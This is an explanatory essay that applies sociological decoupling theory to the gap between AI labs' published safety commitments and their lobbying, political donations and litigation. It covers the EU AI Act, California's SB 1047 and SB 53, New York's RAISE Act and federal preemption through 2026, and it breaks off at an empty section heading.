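# Safety missions and political conduct at AI labs: why they diverge and whether employees can close the gap

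## What is decoupling, and what counts as an AI lab's political conduct?

An AI company can publish a charter that puts safety first and also oppose an AI safety law. Sociologists who study organizations use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between what an organization formally says it does and what it does. They have studied such gaps since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and industrial firms.

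The developers of the largest AI models, often called AI labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They differ in size and legal form, but each has published some commitment to safety or the public benefit in a charter, a set of principles, a framework for testing dangerous models or its governing legal documents. That commitment is the lab's safety mission. The labs also take part in politics, as large companies generally do.

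### Formal structure and daily work

In the founding text on decoupling, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) separated an organization's formal structure from its day-to-day work. Formal structure is the organization on paper: its offices, departments, positions and programmes, and the goals and policies that link them. The standard theory of the time held that organizations build such structures because complicated work needs coordination. Meyer and Rowan thought this explained only part of what researchers kept finding. People often broke rules and failed to carry out decisions, and inspections were too vague to control much, yet formal structures kept growing.

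Meyer and Rowan's explanation was that organizations seek legitimacy. Laws, public opinion, professional training and the courts' idea of negligence all carry expectations about what a proper organization should have. Meyer and Rowan called these expectations myths because people take them for granted whether or not they improve the work, though a myth in this sense may also be good practice. An organization that adopts the expected departments and procedures looks responsible, attracts money and support, and has a better chance of surviving. In one of their examples, organizations adopted safety and environmental programmes as safety and pollution became public issues with their own laws and professions.

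But the expected structure often gets in the way of the work, or clashes with a structure that another audience expects. An organization could resist the expectation, admit that its structure does not fit its work, or promise reform, but Meyer and Rowan thought each would put its legitimacy or support at risk. It is easier to keep the structure and loosen its connection to the work. Managers leave the work to professionals and do not inspect it closely. They state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

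They describe the parts of a structure as coming loose "from activities and from each other". Later summaries tend to omit "from each other", but it matters for AI labs because two departments can each do exactly what their job descriptions require and still work against each other. A lab's safety team and its government-affairs office could be such a pair.

A company can be decoupled without anyone lying or planning the gap. Meyer and Rowan described decoupled organizations as running on good faith, with people assuming that their colleagues do what their titles suggest and politely overlooking signs that they don't. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When a firm's responses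 arose locally, without company-wide coordination, the gap could be intentional or unplanned.

### Two kinds of gap

For decades, most researchers used "decoupling" to mean adopting a policy without carrying it out, which is called policy-practice decoupling. For example, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, large US corporations were under outside pressure to show that they kept their managers in check, and many responded by formally adopting programmes to buy back their own shares. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed such programmes over six years and found that some firms bought the shares, while others largely failed to carry out the plans they had adopted.

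Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this common understanding hid a more prevalent and consequential form, called means-ends decoupling. The organization carries out its policy, but the policy does little for the goal behind it. Nestlé, for instance, put its policy into practice, with substantial efforts to set up a system for monitoring and remedying child labour in its supply chain, including local training. Many years later, the system had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms, according to a Fair Labor Association report cited in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024).

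Outside monitoring can reduce policy-practice decoupling by pushing a company to do what it promised, but it helps much less with means-ends decoupling, where the promised activity does not work. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, reviewed 60 articles and described a typical path from the first to the second. An organization adopts a policy for show, comes under pressure to carry it out, puts in real effort, and still misses the goal. If that pattern holds for AI, closer checking of whether labs run the tests they promise should reduce policy-practice decoupling but leave means-ends decoupling largely untouched.

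Both kinds of decoupling can occur in the same field and with the same practice. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofits around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some plans were symbolic from the start, while others had become routine with little connection to the organization's main purpose.

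Means-ends decoupling has a narrower and a wider sense. Athanasopoulou and colleagues use the term when a policy fails to achieve its intended goal. Bromley, Hwang and Powell also apply it to practices that an organization carries out competently but that have only a tenuous link to its core goals. Their examples include recycling and political action committees, the funds through which companies and other groups support candidates. In this wider sense, a company's political fund may itself be the decoupled practice. The narrower sense is more useful for AI labs because almost any side activity could qualify under the wider one. The narrower sense also requires the critic to name a goal and show that the policy does not serve it.

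Recoupling is the closing of a gap between policy and practice. According to de Bree and Stoopendaal's *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation* (2018), few scholars have studied it, and those few have mostly dealt with policies that organizations had failed to carry out. Drawing on work by the sociologist András Tilcsik, they describe how an organization can adopt a policy symbolically and then hire people with the skills to implement it, such as compliance officers. The new staff spread their own view of how the organization should run, and if that view prevails, practice comes to match the policy. An organization can also close the gap by rewriting the policy to match what it already does.

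### Political conduct and its channels

Lyon, in *The Meaning of Corporate Political Responsibility*, defines corporate political activity as "any attempts by a company to influence the political process". Rice Business reports a definition from the management scholars Douglas Schuler, Kathleen Rehbein and Colby Green that adds a motive: firms try to sway public policy to advance their market goals. But an AI lab may say that it lobbies for the sake of safety, and whether that is true should not be settled by definition. Lyon's definition specifies no motive, but it covers only the company itself. Executives can act with their own money, and both they and their companies can act through groups they fund. An AI lab's political conduct is therefore what the company, its executives or groups they fund do to influence law and elections. It includes litigation with that aim as well as the main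 channels below.

| Channel (United States) | Who acts | What the public can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | The company's own lobbyists, or a lobbying firm it hires | Spending and other basic facts that lobbyists must report |
| Letters on bills | The company in its own name, or an association for its members | The text, if the sender or the recipient releases it |
| Super PAC | A separate political committee, with money from companies, individuals or other groups | Its donors and its spending |
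| 501(c)(4) group | A nonprofit "social welfare" organization | Some of its political spending, but generally not its donors |
| Trade association | The association's staff, on behalf of the members | Its public positions, but generally not what each member paid towards a campaign |
| Executives' personal giving | An individual, with his or her own money | Larger gifts to candidates and super PACs, under the donor's name |

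A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the US tax code, may do political work as long as politics is not its "primary" activity. The same limit applies to trade associations. Companies have been largely free to use these routes since 2010, when the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that independent political spending by corporations is protected speech.

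Money can also move between these channels. Lyon describes how a 501(c)(4) group can collect money without disclosing its donors and pass it to a super PAC to spend. The super PAC must disclose its own donors, but it lists the group rather than the people or companies that funded the group.

According to figures Lyon reproduces, outside groups spent about $3.3 billion on US elections in the 2020 cycle, up from about $500 million ten years earlier, and disclosed lobbying came to around $7 billion in each two-year cycle of that decade. These sums understate the total because people who do much the same work as lobbyists but call themselves advisers escape the disclosure rules. By one estimate, this "shadow lobbying" is about as large as the disclosed kind. Lyon also counts less obvious activities as political, including funding for think tanks, strategic philanthropy, and messages that encourage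 a company's employees to be politically active.

What a critic can conclude about a lab depends on who acted. A lab that sends a letter on its own letterhead is stating its own position. A lab that belongs to a trade association is one member among many, and may disagree with some of what the association does while still paying its dues. A founder who gives their own money to a super PAC has not legally committed the lab to anything. The gift still belongs in an account of the lab's political conduct, particularly if the founder also runs the lab's policy, but treating it as the lab's own act requires a further argument.

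### What a safety charter leaves out

Most research on decoupling compares a policy with the activity it covers, such as a buyback plan with share purchases or a child-labour policy with conditions on farms. An AI lab's safety charter, however, usually covers how the company builds, tests and releases its models, and contains little about lobbying. A lab may therefore keep all its written promises and still work against their purpose through its lobbying.

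Environmental scholars have described the same problem. *CSR Needs CPR* (Lyon, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) points out that a company's lobbying can affect environmental quality more than its efforts to clean up its own operations, yet most measures of corporate sustainability leave lobbying out. (The initials stand for corporate social responsibility and corporate political responsibility.) A firm could score well on its own emissions while helping to defeat a law that would have cut everyone's.

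De Bree and Stoopendaal studied an experiment in which the Dutch health inspectorate examined how care organizations managed quality and safety. They traced a path from an organization's goals to its written rules, from the rules to daily practice, and from practice to outcomes. A gap can open at any of these steps, and the path helps locate it. Bromley and Powell's model starts from the written policy, so it leaves out the first step, where rules that everyone follows perfectly may still not cover the whole goal.

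An invented case shows why the definition matters. Suppose a developer called Tarn has a charter whose stated purpose is to make advanced AI safe for everyone. The charter's only firm rule is that Tarn will test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons, before releasing it. Tarn does so every time and publishes the results. A state legislature then takes up a bill that would require every large developer to run similar tests. Tarn gives $5 million to a super PAC, which runs ads against the legislators who support the bill.

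Tarn promised tests and ran them, so this is not policy-practice decoupling. It would be if Tarn had also promised in its charter to support mandatory testing, because the same donation would then break that promise.

Whether there is means-ends decoupling depends on how one interprets the goal. If the goal is that Tarn's own models do no harm, the policy works as long as the tests catch the dangerous ones. If the goal is safe AI for everyone, there is arguably a gap, because the tests do little about rivals who skip theirs. But that gap would exist even if Tarn had spent nothing on politics. Means-ends decoupling concerns what the testing achieves, and it doesn't obviously cover the campaign, which is a separate activity that works against that goal.

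Meyer and Rowan's older formulation fits the campaign better. The testing team and the government-affairs office belong to one structure and both do their jobs, but nobody makes their work consistent. De Bree and Stoopendaal's first step also fits, because Tarn's purpose covers everyone while its rule covers only Tarn's models.

Under the general definition, Tarn is decoupled only if its statement of purpose counts as part of what it formally says it does. The gap must also last, so a single donation would hardly be enough, but a campaign over several legislative sessions would be. Tarn's managers might answer that the bill is bad, that it would write today's tests into law when better ones are on the way, and that opposing it serves the charter. If they are right about the bill, there is no contradiction to explain, but we can't determine whether they are right from any definition of decoupling.

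If the chief executive had instead given the $5 million personally, the effect on the bill would be the same and the gift would still be political conduct, but Tarn could say that it had taken no position as an organization. If a trade association had given the money, Tarn could say that it had paid its dues for other reasons.

If Tarn decided to recouple, it could stop funding the campaign or add a rule on lobbying to the charter and follow it. It could also narrow the charter's purpose to the safety of its own models, which would close the gap formally while the advertisements continued.

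## What have AI labs promised about safety, and what have they done in politics?

Tarn had one charter and made one donation, but the real companies have rewritten their promises several times and act in politics through several channels. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about their purpose. Google, Meta and Microsoft sold other products long before they built large AI models, and they have mostly published principles and testing procedures.

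The five companies share one set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they and eleven others signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a framework setting out when a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. The commitments do not cover lobbying.

### OpenAI's Charter and its successors

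OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. It said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to avoid uses of AI that harm people or "unduly concentrate power".

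In the Charter's most unusual clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions.

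Politics comes up only briefly. OpenAI promised to share research on policy and standards, and argued that it had to build leading systems itself because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It did not mention legislation or elections.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The campaign group Not For Private Gain compared the final arrangement with an earlier plan and found that the Charter had survived, including its stop-and-assist clause. Under the earlier plan, the clause would have lapsed by default.

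OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. Fortune (2026) reviewed the organization's filings year by year. In the filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", without any need to generate a financial return. The current mission does not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, told the magazine that this omission will make it hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety.

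In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* does not repeat the stop-and-assist clause. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He wanted democratic processes, and not only AI labs, to settle the key decisions about AI. He also promised that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its operating principles change.

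OpenAI made its first detailed promises about politics in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, dated June 1, 2026. The company said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. This denial does not mention trade associations or 501(c)(4) groups. OpenAI asked the public to judge its views by what it says and does publicly, and promised to argue for strong safety standards "directly, transparently, and in our own name". It also criticized astroturfing, which is disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one.

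Two days later, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda that backed three state laws or bills as models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It described their common elements as transparency, public reporting on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and enforceable accountability. It also asked Congress to require evaluations of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, OpenAI wants it to preempt state laws on the same risks.

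Unlike Tarn, then, OpenAI has made written promises that its political conduct could break.

### Anthropic's legal form and scaling policy

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's board.

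Anthropic's best-known promise is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The original policy used if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development if the required safeguards were not ready.

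Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported that the rules had pushed it to build better safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also said that other parts of the plan had failed. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. Federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models alone.

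The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic must report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Four more revisions followed by July. Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, but it promises to match them in some cases where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also aims to advance them through policy advocacy and industry groups, and it thinks the best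 way to implement them is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers. Anthropic has thus made political work part of its safety policy, which OpenAI did not do in the Charter.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018. They set seven objectives, including benefiting society, avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 Google replaced them with a shorter document built around bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and dropped the list of excluded applications. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, gives the details of testing and defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards.

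Meta's main safety document is the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under it, Meta will not release a model it judges to be "high" risk until it has reduced the risk, and it will stop development if the risk is "critical". Meta has no equivalent of OpenAI's duty to humanity.

Microsoft adopted six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It turned them into internal requirements in its Responsible AI Standard, and in February 2025 it added a Frontier Governance Framework for its most capable models. In its May 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI*, Microsoft called for a government agency to license the most powerful models.

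### The EU AI Act, 2022 and 2023

The earliest well-documented lobbying by one of the new labs was in Brussels. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and places heavy duties on those it classes as "high risk", such as systems that screen job applicants. Lawmakers were considering whether to include general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks, in that class.

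In September 2022, OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper to EU officials that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also objected to a proposed amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. It thought a separate rule requiring companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI would be enough. *Time* obtained the paper from the European Commission through freedom of information requests and reported on it in June 2023.

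The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave providers of the large underlying models a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks and taking steps to prevent illegal content. This outcome can't be attributed to OpenAI alone, since Google and Microsoft had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applies a model to a risky purpose, and many others worked on the text. OpenAI told *Time* that it had commented at policymakers' request.

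Meanwhile, in May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license powerful models. That month he also told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

The Act became law in 2024. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

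### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate the largest AI models, in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a Tech Policy Press commentary critical of OpenAI, its main requirements were third-party audits, incident reports, pre-deployment safety protocols and whistleblower protections. The bill would also have set up a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused catastrophic harm.

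OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that rules on frontier AI and national security should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Meta objected mainly to the bill's effect on developers who release their models for anyone to download and modify. Microsoft took no public position itself, but TechNet, a trade association it belongs to, lobbied against the bill.

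In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes that happened or were imminent, rather than penalize poor safety practices before any harm occurred. It also wanted legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. Wiener accepted several of the requests, but not all, and removed the agency. In August Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". He added that the company was not certain of this, and he did not endorse the bill.

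After the legislature passed the bill, OpenAI lobbied Newsom to veto it, according to Tech Policy Press. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how they were used.

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It did not require audits or make developers liable for catastrophes. Companies could be fined up to $1 million per violation.

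On September 8, 2025, Anthropic became the first of the five companies to endorse SB 53. It wrote that it would prefer a federal law but that powerful AI would be developed whether or not Congress had acted. OpenAI neither endorsed nor formally opposed the bill. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had proposed in a letter to Newsom that California treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with CAISI. TechNet and other trade associations for large technology companies opposed the bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto. OpenAI and Meta then spoke favourably of the law.

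### The campaign for federal preemption

A single federal law could override all such state bills. In March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its AI plans, OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily work with the federal government on security in exchange for relief from state rules. Google asked for federal legislation to preempt state laws on frontier models.

In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. OpenAI and Google pushed for the provision, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would create legal uncertainty and hold back innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were also urging the Senate to adopt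 it. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly disagreed with the idea.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a *New York Times* essay in June, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard that would require developers to publish how they test for serious risks. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress or the courts can set those laws aside.

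In 2025, OpenAI supported a moratorium that came with no federal safety rules. By June 2026 it had changed its position, and its 2026 agenda supports preemption only when a comprehensive federal framework is in place.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required safety plans and incident reports, but it also barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

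Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, after its sponsors agreed to amend it. The agreed changes brought it much closer to California's SB 53. They removed the ban on deploying dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created a state office to oversee developers.

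Only part of the companies' role in this is publicly known. In June, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had criticized the earlier text as too broad in places and its fines as too harsh. The AI Alliance, an industry and academic group founded by Meta and IBM, paid for advertisements against the bill. When Hochul signed the softened version, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support and continued to call for a federal law.

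*OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI "successfully influenced" the California and New York laws. Curi describes a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules and so create a national standard without Congress. She does not specify which provisions OpenAI changed.

The table below covers the four measures on which the companies' positions are best documented. "None known" means a company took no prominent public position in its own name, though it may have lobbied privately or through a trade association.

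| Company | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (federal, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought changes; welcomed the signed law | Supported | Supported the amended version |
| Anthropic | Sought changes; then cautiously favourable, without endorsing | Supported | Opposed | Criticized the earlier text; supported the amended version |
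| Google | Opposed | None known | Supported | None known |
| Meta | Opposed | None known before passage; welcomed the signed law | Supported, through lobbyists | None known; the AI Alliance, which it co-founded, opposed |
| Microsoft | None known; its trade association opposed | None known | Supported, through lobbyists | None known |

### The subpoenas and Joshua Achiam's objection

In 2025 OpenAI also used the courts in a way that some of its critics considered political. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued the company over its move away from nonprofit control. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. They included Encode, a small group that had helped write SB 53, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

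On October 10, 2025, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner to serve him a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project wrote that OpenAI had asked for records of his group's conversations about the restructuring with journalists, congressional offices and others.

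Kwon defended the subpoenas the same day. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. Encode denied taking money from Musk. Litigation counts as political conduct only if it aims to influence law, and the two sides dispute whether that was OpenAI's aim. The request for messages about SB 53 is the strongest evidence for Calvin's reading, since that bill had no obvious connection with Musk's claims.

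Joshua Achiam, whose job as OpenAI's head of mission alignment was to help the company keep to its stated purpose, answered Calvin publicly on X. He began by saying that his remarks might put his career at risk, then wrote, "This doesn't seem great." He argued that OpenAI had a duty to all of humanity and should not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam was applying the Charter's language to OpenAI's conduct towards its critics, a subject the Charter does not mention.

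### Money for elections

Until 2025 the labs' political spending went mainly on lobbying. Meta was the first of the five to set up its own super PACs. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce money's influence in politics, reported that Meta had pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two of them. One covers California and the other, the American Technology Excellence Project, covers other states. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million, including money for two more committees, one supporting Republicans and the other Democrats. Meta's committees focus on state elections and back candidates friendly to the AI industry.

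Anthropic has funded candidates on the other side of the argument. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption that would leave states with weaker protections. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) reported a second gift of $20 million in late July. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group with allied super PACs, not a super PAC as Earle describes it, so it generally would not have had to name Anthropic as a donor.

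One of Public First Action's largest efforts was for Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It gave $3 million to a committee backing him, part of what Earle describes as a $10 million effort by groups with ties to Anthropic. Bores lost the primary. Amodei also donates personally, including $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*).

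OpenAI's case is harder to classify. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes OpenAI as a backer of super PACs that want to block state AI rules, but OpenAI denies this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave some of the money for the largest of these super PACs, Leading the Future. The company says they gave it in a personal capacity.

Google and Microsoft have longer-established channels in their traditional political action committees, which collect limited contributions from employees and give them to candidates of both parties.

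### Federal lobbying in 2026

The older companies still spend the most on lobbying in Washington. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million, Google's parent Alphabet $4.1 million, Microsoft $2.6 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Issue One totals reproduced by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had both set records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

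Meta spent nearly $6 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Issue One. Alphabet paid 111 lobbyists and Meta paid 86. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, and that its lobbyists worked on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

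In the latest lobbying filings, which cover July to September, Meta again spent the most of the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. That brings its total for the first nine months to about $19 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. POGO counts spending differently from Issue One, so its total is not comparable with the quarterly figures above.

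These sums don't show which side a company took. Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbyists both list "artificial intelligence" on their forms, even though the two companies were on opposite sides of the moratorium in 2025. The totals also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where most of the bills in the table were decided.

### Congress and the White House accord in late 2026

Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, according to a count that POGO cites. The companies have mostly said publicly what a federal law should contain, and their positions on particular bills are harder to find. OpenAI's agenda, for instance, names three state measures but no bill in Congress.

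In outline, OpenAI wants mandatory federal testing followed by preemption. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) sets out the same approach, proposing to build a national framework on the emerging consensus among the states and to strengthen CAISI. Stanciuc's *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (2026) reported that by November the company was preparing a campaign for "speed limits" on AI. In a memo that *Politico* published the day before the midterm elections, Lehane placed his approach between people who would let AI advance without such limits and those who would leave control to "a self-appointed elite". He argued strongly against a moratorium on data centres, warning that it could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

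Anthropic wants federal rules that tighten as models become more dangerous, and it has promised to publish proposals for such a "regulatory ladder". Its scaling policy goes further than OpenAI's agenda in one respect, since it describes a role for outside bodies that would decide whether a developer's argument that its system is safe is adequate.

Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the 2025 moratorium, and that support is still the clearest evidence of their views on federal legislation. It does not show what they think of the newer bills, which would set federal safety rules but differ in how they treat state law.

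On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Microsoft did not sign. The signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) lists Brockman, Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai among the executives who met the president.

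Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

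## How can one tell whether lobbying contradicts a safety mission?

The positions companies took on these bills are not enough to show which of them acted against their missions. A company that cares about safety may oppose a safety bill because it expects the bill to do harm or waste resources. It may be wrong about the bill and still be acting in good faith. Lobbying contradicts a safety mission only when the company works against something its mission commits it to support, for reasons that could not come from that mission. Outsiders can rarely see those reasons, so they have to infer them from what the company asks for and how its position changes.

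### What the companies say in their defence

Companies often argue that state laws will conflict, and in 2025 OpenAI and Google both warned of a patchwork. A developer usually releases one model for the whole country, so it has to satisfy every state at once. Sometimes obeying one state's law means breaking another's, but more often the laws merely differ, and a company can meet them all by following the strictest. For example, a developer that can report an incident within New York's 72 hours can also meet California's longer deadline. Complying with different laws still takes money and staff time, and the burden would grow if thirty states each wrote their own definitions. That is a good reason to want one federal standard, but a much weaker reason to support, as OpenAI did in 2025, a moratorium that puts nothing in place of the state laws.

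Companies also object that a bill may target the wrong risks or the wrong firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to support the general point that a safety rule can backfire. It treats AI development as a game between a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. The developer then chooses how safe and capable to make the AI model, and the specialist builds on the result. A weak minimum for the specialist alone could make the final product less safe. Suitable minimums for both raised safety and performance above their levels without regulation.

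A company could therefore oppose a safety law for the sake of safety. But in Brussels, Google and Microsoft favoured an arrangement close to the one that backfires in the model, where rules cover only those who apply the technology. They did not ask for those rules to be weak, however.

Another defence is that slowing down a careful lab helps careless ones. Anthropic uses this argument in its scaling policy to explain why it will not promise to pause alone. The argument has less force against a law, which slows every developer it covers, but it still applies to competition from developers outside the law's reach, particularly in China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by removing safety oversight to dominate AI. Abiri accepts that AI creates national security problems but thinks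 they call for stronger regulation. The strength of the defence depends largely on how much a particular rule would slow a developer down. Having to publish a safety framework it has already written would hardly slow a company, but having to wait for a licence might.

The last defence is that a lab needs access to officials if it wants a say in federal testing, and may support politicians to keep their goodwill even when it dislikes their other positions. This defence is hard to check because it could justify almost any donation. It would be more convincing if the lab could point to a safety measure that its access had helped to win.

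### Brockman's donations

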